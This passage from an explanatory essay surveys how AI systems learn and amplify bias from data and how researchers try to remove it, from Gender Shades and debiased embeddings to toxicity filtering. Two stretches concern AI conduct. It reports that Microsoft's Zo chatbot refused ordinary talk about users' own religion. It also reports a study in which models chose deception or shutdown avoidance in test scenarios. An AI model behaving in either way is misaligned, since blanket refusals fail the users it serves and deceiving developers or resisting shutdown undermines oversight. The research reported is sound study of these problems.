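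Better instructions for the people labelling the tweets would probably have helped, but more labels of the same kind would not have. This supports the data-selection reading if "selection" includes how people label the data as well as which tweets they label.

### Errors with no unfair judgement to copy

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend under "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the program from using the label.

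The program could have made this comparison, an old racist insult, without ever encountering the insult. Word embeddings pick up people's stereotypes from text, but here every training picture might have had the right label. If very few of the people pictured had dark skin, the program would have learned what a person looks like mainly from light faces. A dark face in poor light could then match its pictures of gorillas better than its pictures of people.

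Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer who replied to Alciné on Twitter, said that the program had until recently also confused white faces with dogs and seals. That sounds more like a poor classifier than a slur copied from the training data. The likely explanation is a shortage of dark faces in the training pictures, but Google never published them, so this has not been established. Such a shortage wouldn't excuse the company, because testing the program on enough Black people before the launch would probably have exposed the problem.

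A shortage of examples from one group does harm because training tries to improve the average result across all examples. In a made-up example, a program must choose between two rules for telling men from women in 1,000 photographs, 950 of people from a large group and 50 of people from a small one.

| | Errors in large group (950) | Errors in small group (50) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
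| Rule B | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Training picks rule A because it makes fewer errors in total, although it gets 40 per cent of the small group wrong. With 500 people from each group and the same error rates, rule A would make about 205 errors and rule B about 41, so training would pick rule B. All the labels are correct in both collections.

A more flexible model might find a rule that suits both groups, but it would still have only 50 pictures of the small group to learn from. It could easily treat an accidental feature of those pictures, such as the lighting, as relevant. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) describes how models usually fit better to features that appear often in the data.

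### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known measurement of such a failure. They tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people were light-skinned, so a company's program could score well on them while doing badly on people with darker skin.

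Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the faces into darker and lighter with a scale that dermatologists use for skin type. The table shows the programs' error rate for each group.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
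| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs judged 88 to 94 per cent of faces correctly overall, but two of them were wrong about one in three darker-skinned women.

When a system classifies a Black woman as a man, the usual explanation is that its training data contained too few Black and female faces, according to *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on whether algorithms can be biased. The paper traces that shortage to who works in computer science departments and where in the world people get to do research. Prejudiced labels are an unlikely cause, since hardly anyone would label a woman as a man because of her skin.

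The companies had not disclosed their training pictures, so this too is an inference. But Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, which a general shortage of dark faces would not explain. Its training set may have lacked pictures of dark-skinned women in particular. The program may also have tended to answer "man" when neither label clearly fit, which would produce few errors for men and many for women.

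A second audit, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019, found that the companies had improved quickly. The error rate for darker women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. The speed of the improvement suggests that human culture had not made the original error unavoidable.

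People often cite these figures in discussions of wrongful arrests. *When the algorithm is wrong* (Macdonald, 2026) describes three Black Americans falsely accused after facial recognition errors, including Robert Williams, who spent 30 hours in custody for someone else's crime. The police in such cases use programs that match a face from a video to one in a database. *Gender Shades* tested only programs that guess a person's gender, so its error rates don't apply to face matching, although a shortage of dark faces in the training data could make both kinds of program less accurate.

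### From two to one to near certainty

The programs discussed so far either copied their data or failed where they had little data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that some programs' output was more stereotyped than the pictures they had learned from.

One of the programs looked at a photograph and named the activity and the participants, such as "cooking" and "woman". It learned from imSitu, a collection of labelled pictures gathered from the web, of which the researchers used about 60,000. They measured the gender skew of an activity as the share of its pictures that show a man:

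b(cooking, man) = c(cooking, man) / [c(cooking, man) + c(cooking, woman)]

Here c is the number of pictures with both labels. The researchers calculated this share for the training pictures, then for the labels the trained program gave to new pictures of the same kind.

| Pictures of cooking | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| New pictures, as labelled by the program | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

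The figures in the paper's abstract are easy to misread. According to the abstract, cooking is over 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men in the training set, and the program amplifies the disparity to 68 per cent. Both figures appear to be the gap between women's and men's shares. A reader who took 68 per cent to be the share of women would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

The shift was even larger for "serving", where men were 40 per cent of the people in the training pictures but 12 per cent in the program's labels. "Tuning" shifted less, from 88 per cent men to 100 per cent. Across all activities, though, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any growth. In a second experiment, with objects such as forks and keyboards, the skew grew by an average of 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed growth.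 In both experiments, the skew grew more where it was already large.

For example, suppose a program is given 300 pictures of people cooking, 200 of women and 100 of men, with all the faces hidden. The program can tell only that someone is cooking, so its best guess for each picture is "woman", which has a two-thirds chance of being right. If it makes that guess every time, it labels all 300 people as women, and a two-to-one ratio in the data becomes 300 to zero in the output.

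If accuracy is all that counts, always answering "woman" is better than keeping the original proportions. It gets 100 of the 300 wrong. Answering "woman" at random two thirds of the time would get about 133 wrong, because it would mislabel a third of the women and two thirds of the men.

Real pictures usually contain some evidence of gender. If the faces are visible in half of the 300 pictures, the program can correctly label 100 women and 50 men. It labels the other 150 people as women, so men make up 50 of the 300 labels, or 17 per cent. This happens to be very close to what Zhao and colleagues found.

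In between are pictures that give a partial clue. For these, the ratio in the training data works as a handicap:

P(woman | picture) / P(man | picture) = 2 × P(picture | woman) / P(picture | man)

The last fraction compares how likely such a picture would be if the cook were a woman and if the cook were a man. The program answers "man" only if the picture fits "man" more than twice as well as "woman". The less information a program can extract from a picture, the more its answer depends on what is usual. Zhao and colleagues' program did not extract this information very well, and got both the activity and the participants right only about 24 per cent of the time.

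The program chose the activity as well as the gender, so it could also have raised the share of women by labelling a woman near a stove as cooking when she was cleaning. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) later separated these two kinds of error, which the original score mixes together.

As in the first route, Google Translate turned every nurse into "she" because it chose the likeliest output. But in the chatbots that Henderson and colleagues tested, choosing the likeliest reply almost eliminated hate speech. This rule strengthens majority patterns and suppresses rare ones, so it makes a system worse than its data when the flaw is common and better when the flaw is rare.

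Neither the inheritance reading nor the data-selection reading explains bias amplification well. If the program only inherited the pattern in its pictures, men would do about a third of the cooking in its labels, as they do in the pictures, but the program exaggerates the imbalance. A perfectly representative collection of pictures would produce the same exaggeration if women really did two thirds of the cooking. The builders could avoid it, at least in the simple example, by collecting equal numbers of men and women for each activity, but they would be using data to make up for a fault in how the program turns probabilities into answers.

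### What LeCun and Gebru disagreed about

In June 2020, Yann LeCun commented that systems are biased when data is biased, referring to PULSE, a program that had turned a blurred image of Barack Obama into a white man. The problem he described was a group missing from the data. Stinson treats the comment as typical of a view popular among AI researchers, which is to blame such failures on people or data, and preferably on data. The year before, LeCun had shared a newspaper article arguing that biased data are easier to fix than biased people.

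Timnit Gebru replied that she was tired of this framing and wrote, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She had co-written *Gender Shades* and was not denying that data matter. LeCun soon listed other causes of bias, including a model's architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it. The argument still turned bitter, and by the end of the month he had announced that he was leaving Twitter.

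Stinson separates the question of where a bias is in a system from the question of who is responsible for it. Much of the quarrel came from these two questions. LeCun was answering the first, while Gebru was mostly concerned with the second and with who gets harmed. Someone can fully accept LeCun's diagnosis of PULSE and still ask why the researchers used a collection of mostly white faces and why nobody checked the result before releasing it.

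There was a real disagreement about the first question as well, and a formula in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) helps to locate it. The paper splits the gap between two groups in a program's predictions into four parts:

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

D is the gap between the groups, f is the outcome that matters, such as doing good work, and g is the outcome the builders chose to measure, such as having been hired. The letter r stands for the limited information in a person's file, h for the best possible prediction from that information, and t for the prediction the trained program makes.

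The terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition, but it is useful for showing what each remedy can change. D(f) is real disadvantage, which no change to the program removes. The first bracket measures how far the recorded verdict departs from the truth, so it includes copied judgements. The second measures the effect of leaving information out of the file.

The last bracket is the error that arises because the program has to estimate its answers from a limited sample. It includes error caused by having too little data and error caused by a training method that prioritises the majority. More data would reduce this error, and a different method might too. LeCun's comment emphasised more data, and his critics thought he placed too little responsibility on the people who design the methods.

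Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) for examining methods as a source of bias. Engineers choose a model's architecture, the penalty for errors, how long to train and whether to shrink the finished model to run on a phone. Stinson quotes her point that such choices "express a preference for final model behavior". Hooker observed that engineers readily accept this about accuracy on a test, and she saw no reason why it should not also be true of bias.

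Her evidence included work she had contributed to on shrinking neural networks. Researchers removed most of the connections in a trained network and found that its overall accuracy hardly changed. The new errors fell disproportionately on kinds of example that were rare in the data. The training data had not changed, so the extra harm came from the decision to shrink the model.

Hooker also doubted that builders can always repair the data. To balance a collection, they have to know which groups are missing, and many collections don't record race or sex. The Commission for Racial Equality had met the same difficulty in 1988 and recommended adding a question about race to the application form, because nobody could otherwise tell whether a medical school was treating applicants fairly.

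In Hooker's example of the shrunken network, though, the method harms examples that were already rare, so the data determine which group is exposed and the method affects how much it suffers. The same is true of an example that Stinson takes from research on k-means, a standard procedure for dividing points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the centres of the clusters to keep the total distance from the points small. If there are two centres to place, and the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means can put both centres in the large group and treat the small one as outliers. A modified procedure gives each group its own centre. The points are artificial and contain no human prejudice, but the problem still depends on one group being smaller.

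Stinson describes a case that is harder to blame on data, the British school grades of 2020. Officials cancelled final exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could not give a pupil the top grade if nobody at that school had ever earned it, however good the pupil was. The data included every school's record, so no group was missing, and exam results are arguably fairer than teachers' grades. The fault was in the model's design, which let a school's history limit an individual pupil's grade.

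*Biased Programmers?* (2020) compared some of these causes in an experiment where about 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's scores on a maths test. The researchers chose at random which engineers got better training data, a reminder about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers who were women, came from minorities or showed little gender bias on the Implicit Association Test did not write less biased programs than the others.

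This supports LeCun's view of how much the data contributes, at least for one task. It also weakens the idea that programmers write their own prejudices into the code. It doesn't refute Hooker, whose argument doesn't depend on programmers being prejudiced. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder, so even in this experiment the data's effect depended partly on what people did with it.

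## Attempts to remove the learned flaws

Under the data-selection reading, better data should remove a learned flaw, so attempts to remove such flaws test that reading. A simple correction that leaves the system as useful as before would also support the reading, but much less so if the flaw remains hidden or returns with further training.

### Taking gender out of the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected the Google News embedding after training, without changing the text it had learned from. They started with the gender direction g and their list of words gendered by definition, which their classifier had extended to 6,449 of the full embedding's three million words and phrases. They treated all the others, including "nurse", as words that should be gender-neutral.

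For each neutral word with vector w, they then removed the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Because g has length 1, w · g measures how far w extends in the gender direction. They rescaled w′ to length 1 and called this step "neutralize". Another step, "equalize", adjusted pairs such as "she" and "he" so that the two words differed only in gender, by equal amounts in opposite directions.

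An invented example with two numbers per word shows why the method needs both steps. Let g be (1, 0), "nurse" (0.6, 0.8), "she" (0.8, 0.6) and "he" (−0.6, 0.8). All have length 1, so their dot products are also their cosine similarities. For "nurse", w · g is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1.

| Stage | "nurse" | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
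|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralizing | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalizing | (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After the first step, "nurse" has no gender component but is now closer to "he", because "he" has the larger second number. Equalizing gives both pronouns the average of their second numbers, 0.7, and sets their first numbers so that the vectors have length 1 again. "She" becomes (0.71, 0.7) and "he" becomes (−0.71, 0.7), so "nurse" is equally close to both.

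The correction seemed to work very well. Crowdworkers saw a stereotype in 19 per cent of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" before the correction and in 6 per cent after it. The embedding's scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. Equalizing erases some useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. The researchers offered a gentler version for such cases, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

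Taken alone, these results would suggest that simple algebra can separate the prejudice from the meaning, contrary to Narayanan's warning that removing one damages the other.

### What the correction left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the corrected vectors still contained gender information, without using the gender direction. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition. They then used k-means clustering to divide the corrected vectors for these words into two groups, without giving the algorithm any information about which way each word had leaned.

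They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict from the corrected vectors of 4,000 others whether each had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would be right half the time. They repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding whose makers had changed the training to concentrate gender information in a single number that users could drop.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
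|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that k-means grouped by original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| New words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

So most of the supposedly removed grouping was still there. Men's names also remained closer to career words, and women's names to family words.

The associations survive because the correction barely changes how similar most words are to each other. Suppose two words have similarity w · v, and extend a and b along the gender direction. After neutralizing, their similarity is

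(w · v − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.5 and each extends 0.3 along the gender direction g, the correction lowers their similarity only to 0.45. If each extends 0.08, the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured for occupations, their similarity falls only to 0.497. After the correction, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program can infer the removed gender association from them.

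Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, and their correction weakened some of them. For example, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped down the list of occupations nearest "softball". Those similarities were weak to begin with and came largely from gender, so removing gender made a visible difference, but stronger similarities hardly changed.

The 92.5 per cent probably overstates how much prejudice remained. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones "rookie" and "training camp", so k-means may partly have separated clothing and motherhood from sport. An embedding has to distinguish those subjects to be useful. But if subject matter gives away gender, no correction can remove every trace of gender without removing some of the subject matter, which is close to what Narayanan said.

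Gonen and Goldberg thought the indirect associations mattered more than the famous analogies, which they called "party tricks". A program that screens résumés can usually identify women without the word "she" if it can recognise a cluster of words that women tend to use. Amazon's engineers had worried about this after they made their recruiting tool ignore the word "women's".

### Swapping words in the training text

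Another remedy is to change the training data. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the gendered words swapped, a method they called counterfactual data augmentation. If the data contains "The nurse said she was tired", the method adds "The nurse said he was tired", so that "nurse" appears equally often with each pronoun.

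The researchers tried it on two coreference resolution programs, which score how likely it is that "he" or "she" refers to, say, a doctor mentioned in the same sentence. They measured bias as the gap between the scores for the two pronouns, averaged over many occupations, and accuracy as an F1 score out of 100, which combines precision and recall.

| Remedy | Bias, program A | Accuracy, program A | Bias, program B | Accuracy, program B |
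|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 67.2 | 2.95 | 69.1 |
| Vectors corrected before training | 2.03 | 67.1 | 2.50 | 68.8 |
| Vectors corrected after training | not possible | not possible | 0.90 | 66.0 |
| Swapped text | 1.03 | 67.4 | 0.93 | 69.0 |
| Swapped text and vectors corrected before training | 0.51 | 67.1 | 0.72 | 68.5 |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the bias with almost no loss of performance. Correcting the word vectors removed less. The reason was different in program B, which keeps adjusting its vectors as it learns the task and so relearned much of the stereotype from ordinary text. Correcting the vectors after training avoided this but lowered accuracy by three points, because the rest of the program had adapted to the old vectors. In a third program, which predicted the next word of a text, correcting the vectors after training raised perplexity, a measure of how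 badly a model predicts, from 83 to 1,128, while swapping raised it only to 84.

Lu and colleagues also tracked bias during training on the original text and found that it grew as the programs got better at their tasks. This is what one would expect if the programs were learning the bias from the text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who had found amplified stereotypes in pictures of cooking, also tested swapping in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They found that over 80 per cent of the people called "he" or "she" in a standard training corpus were male, and that the men were more than twice as likely as the women to be mentioned with a job title. They built WinoBias, 3,160 test sentences about pairs of people in 40 occupations. The pronoun's gender never shows whom it refers to, so a program has to use the rest of the sentence.

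They retrained a neural program on the original and swapped text together, replaced people's names with codes such as "E1", and supplied corrected vectors. The program's scores on the harder type of sentence, which requires knowledge of the world, changed as follows.

| | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| After | 62.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |

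The gap shrank from 27.2 points to 2.1, but the average score did not change. The program had lost a shortcut that helped on half the sentences and hurt on the other half, and it was no better at working out who was meant. On ordinary text, its score fell by 0.7 points.

In preliminary tests with coded names, the remaining gap was 7.9 points with corrected vectors alone, 5.9 with swapped text alone, and 1.1 with both.

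These results are the best support so far for the data-selection reading, because the builders changed the data with little effort and most of the measured flaw disappeared. But they created the better text instead of finding it, and they had to know in advance which association they wanted to break. Both teams tested the link between pronouns and jobs, which swapping breaks directly, but neither looked for the indirect groupings that Gonen and Goldberg later found in corrected vectors.

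Swapping also has practical limits. It turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Lu and colleagues didn't swap words that refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become a king, but this exception leaves the original imbalance in those passages. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that dictionary-based swapping can produce ungrammatical sentences and misses words outside the dictionary. Swapping is also much harder in languages with more inflection than English, where, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains, a program has to find and change every word that refers to the same person.

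The method works less well for contempt than for job stereotypes. If someone added a copy of an insulting sentence with the names of two ethnic groups swapped, the corpus would contain one insult for each group, making it balanced but twice as abusive.

### Refusing the subject

To prevent offensive output, Microsoft blocked whole subjects in Zo, the English-language chatbot it released in December 2016. The block was there from the start, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

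Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes occasional conversations with Zo over more than a year. Zo replied sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened. When the user added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also gave a dismissive reply to a message saying that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", but a friendly one to "We have church on Sunday". If a user kept raising a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

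Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, and declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah". The blocked subjects largely matched those that trolls had used against Tay. A rule meant to keep out anti-Semites and people hostile to Islam therefore shut out Jewish and Muslim teenagers. They were far more likely to mention their own religion to a chatbot built for teenagers. The remedy itself caused this harm, since Zo's stock refusals contained no slurs and did not have to be learned from data.

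The block also let some hostile remarks through. In 2017 Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, who had asked about healthcare. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. It had based Zo's personality on public conversations and some private chats. A hostile remark without a coordinated attempt to provoke it fits the view that Zo inherited prejudice from its training data. But one remark is weak evidence, and Zo also learned from its users, so the remark could have come from one of them.

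Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, criticised the simpler blocklists that many people thought Tay should have had. The maker of one popular list said he was willing to block words like "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to catch every slur that shares their letters. That may be sensible for a bot that posts jokes, but Schlesinger and colleagues object that it stops a general chatbot from mentioning Pakistan at all. They add that racist text can remain racist after the slurs are removed.

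They proposed collecting conversations in which people talk about race in many different ways, and training chatbots on those. This approach adds text to the data, whereas a blocklist removes it. They did not test the proposal. Experiments on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge corpora to predict text, have since compared the two approaches.

### Filtering the text of language models

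Developers of LLMs commonly filter toxic text out of the training corpus. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) points out that nobody can check hundreds of billions of pieces of text by hand, and that automatic filters, which usually rely on keyword lists or rules of thumb, often miss text that is toxic only in context. Its method instead estimates how much individual training examples contribute to toxic output, much as Brunet and colleagues did for newspaper articles, and discourages the model from learning the parts that contribute most.

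In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues questioned whether removing toxic text is the right aim. They trained small models, each with about a billion adjustable numbers. Every model got the same amount of C4, a collection of web text that its makers had already filtered. The researchers also added posts from 4chan's /pol/, the board whose users had baited Tay, increasing the proportion in steps from zero to 25 per cent across the models.

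The researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements, and used software to score the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. They did this with and without several corrections, including preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and a written instruction to be respectful.

The third method, steering, is related to the gender correction. The researchers find directions inside the network that separate toxic text from harmless text, and shift the network's internal numbers away from toxicity as it generates text.

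| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic.

Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store rare concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so some concepts share directions. If toxic text is rare in training, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it affects them too. In a very small artificial network, the researchers found that a rare pattern's direction overlapped less with the others as they added examples of it. Among the larger models, those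 trained on 4chan text were also better at recognising toxic text.

The best result in the table, 2.6, came from strong steering of the model trained with 4chan posts. This also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text, more so than it did the model trained without them. Weak steering is the fairer comparison, because it barely affected either model's predictions and still left the model trained with 4chan posts less than half as toxic as the other. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10 per cent bad text and rose again beyond that.

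Even the model trained on filtered text scored 41.4 before correction. Some of this is due to the hateful prompts, which encourage hateful continuations, but it shows that filtering the corpus had not produced a model that reliably avoids them. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment concerned open abuse. Li and colleagues did not test whether training on more sexist text would make subtle job stereotypes easier to correct.

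### Adding good examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared filtering out text with adding it to address a different flaw. They gave models scenarios in which an AI could act as its developers intended or act harmfully for its own benefit, such as by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes AI making the harmful choice.

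They trained several models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the main training data. For another, they left the corpus unfiltered and added about 1 per cent machine-written documents in which an AI faces such a choice and acts well. Another model got the same proportion of documents in which the AI acts badly.

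| Training text | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out bad examples helped, so the flaw came partly from the text. Adding good examples while keeping all the bad ones helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The researchers had written the added documents to match the main questions, so the results on those questions alone would overstate the benefit, but the improvement carried over to questions they had held back.

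Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained very little about AIs in high-stakes situations. Many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. Once every model had received the same further training as an assistant, the one trained on extra bad examples also made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one, which resembles the 4chan result. The models only had to pick between two written options, so this test is weak evidence of how they would behave over a long task.

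### What a clean corpus could achieve

These experiments support the data-selection reading insofar as it holds that the choice of training data matters greatly, since text making up 1 per cent of the data can cut a flaw from 45 per cent to 9. They undermine the version in which the builder's job is to find the bad text and remove it, because the improvement came from including text. In the 4chan experiment, the text that helped was the kind that nearly every filter is designed to remove.

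Programs did learn flaws from ordinary text, and they relearned them when engineers corrected only the vectors. But a model that had absorbed more of a flaw was sometimes easier to correct, so how much a system has inherited is a poor predictor of its final behavior. Narayanan's advice to leave the associations in place and control what the system does with them looks better after these results than it did in 2016, when he had no such experiment to cite.

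Filtering works well for some things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, and that later tampering did not easily restore it. It also finds that filtering gives no such lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. This is probably because dangerous technical knowledge appears in a limited number of documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest. Rudeness, contempt and the idea that nurses are women appear in text of every kind, including passages that no filter would have a reason to remove.

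## From stereotyped associations to misaligned behaviour

A word embedding that places "nurse" near "she" does nothing until somebody builds it into a program. Many people nevertheless took the early cases as a warning about machines that act, and in particular about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users do not want. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

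1. A system trained to reproduce what people write and do will reproduce their flaws.
2. Those flaws include harmful aims, such as dominating others, as well as prejudiced associations.
3. What a system picks up in this way governs how it acts.
4. So machines that imitate people will be misaligned as people are.

The early cases support the claim about flaws fairly well. Embeddings picked up stereotypes about jobs from ordinary text, and the St George's admissions program copied the prejudices of the school's selectors. But a system can show more or less prejudice than its data. The program that labelled pictures of cooking exaggerated the imbalance in its data, while one of the chatbots trained on Twitter produced almost no hate speech when it always chose the most likely reply.

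None of these cases shows a machine acquiring a harmful aim. Watson swore but had no aim of offending anyone, and Amazon's recruiting tool only calculated the scores its engineers had designed it to. An aim should also produce a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, but Tay called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism on the same day.

### What people concluded from Tay

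People who worried about advanced AI argued online about what Tay meant for their concerns. Some thought it meant very little, because Tay had no goals concerning the world and no idea what a Nazi was, whereas a superintelligent machine would understand such things perfectly well. They were right about Tay, but understanding Nazism does not prevent anyone from adopting it. Others blamed the data, arguing that a machine meant to learn human values needs a large sample that 4chan has not skewed.

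The most persuasive contributors thought the developers' failure was the informative part of the case. Companies that build advanced AI will have managers and deadlines much like Microsoft's, and Microsoft could have asked its own staff to try to corrupt Tay before releasing it. This criticism holds whether Tay learned its abuse, repeated old tweets or repeated what users told it to say. Microsoft said it had stress-tested Tay, so the lesson may be that testers miss things, which is about as worrying.

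Matt Scherer, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's account of Tay, also focused on the designers. Most headlines blamed the trolls, and he asked whether people would still blame them when a system with a more important job learned something bad. He had some sympathy for designers, because restricting what a system can learn may also keep it from learning good things. But he expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. A system's bad behaviour may come from thousands of small things learned from many people, none of whom could fairly be held responsible, and some of whom may not know that a machine is learning from them. This happened nearly five years later to the young women whose private messages became Lee Luda's replies.

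*Learning from Tay* (Loukides, 2016), an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, came closest to the full argument from imitation. Loukides wrote that what people fear in AI is their own worst selves brought to life, and that we can do better "only if we ourselves are better". His examples were Tay and the "gorillas" error in Google Photos, which he blamed on a shortage of pictures of Black people.

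His example of Google Photos doesn't support his conclusion. If he was right about the cause, Google could fix the problem with more photographs, without people having to become better first. He also compared Tay to AlphaGo, the Go program that had just beaten one of the world's best players. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but it surpassed the people it first copied by also playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. Human examples limit a machine much less when it has another source of feedback. The rules of Go provide that feedback automatically because they determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a reply was decent.

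### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine can learn from people without becoming like them. In his approach, the machine uses human behaviour as evidence of what people want rather than copying it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only purpose is to satisfy the human, whose wishes it must learn during the game. By watching the person in the mornings, it can learn that coffee is important to the person but "not to itself". It can then make coffee for the person without being asked, whereas a robot that only imitated the person would pour a cup and try to drink it.

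The difference matters most when people behave badly. Suppose a man wants to be healthy but smokes. An imitator would learn to smoke, while Russell's robot would have to work out that the man values his health even though he smokes. Russell admits that this is hard. He wrote in Scientific American that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values. He also wants machines to remain uncertain about their conclusions. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, and proposes that a machine learn to predict which life each person would prefer.

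Malice is harder to deal with than weakness of will. If a man wants to hurt his neighbour, a robot could learn this perfectly and do harm by helping him. Russell wrote in Scientific American that some people are plain evil and "should be neither helped nor emulated". His method explains how a robot can avoid emulating such a man, but the reason not to help him must come from elsewhere, such as the neighbour's preferences. A participant in *Help Understanding Preferences and Evil*, an online discussion of Russell's approach, complained that he gives the impression that he has solved the problem of AI learning bad things when he hasn't. Another argued that even a hostile AI would learn human values, because it would need to plan around them.

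Russell's distinction weakens the argument from imitation by showing that a machine can be designed to learn from people without behaving like them. It is less reassuring about LLMs, because developers first train them to predict human text, which is much closer to imitation than to Russell's game.

### Moral norms in the same text

The argument from imitation is based only on what is bad in human text. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) looked for moral norms in such text, using methods very similar to those that had revealed stereotypes.

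They first took about 20,000 verbs from the Google News embedding and scored each by its closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, as in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They kept the 50 most pleasant as "Dos" and the 50 most unpleasant as "Don'ts". Then they turned to a different program, which represents whole sentences as vectors, and put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". The score for a question was

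bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here q is the vector for the question, a is the vector for the answer "yes" written as a sentence, and b is the same for "no". A negative score means the question is closer to "no".

The Don'ts averaged −0.369 and the Dos −0.007. "Murder" scored −0.515 and "smile" 0.348. Across all 100 verbs, the scores correlated at 0.73 with closeness to pleasant words in the other embedding. The same program contained prejudices as well as norms. In a similar set of questions about jobs, with "he" and "she" in the answers, it linked receptionists and maids with women, and presidents and plumbers with men.

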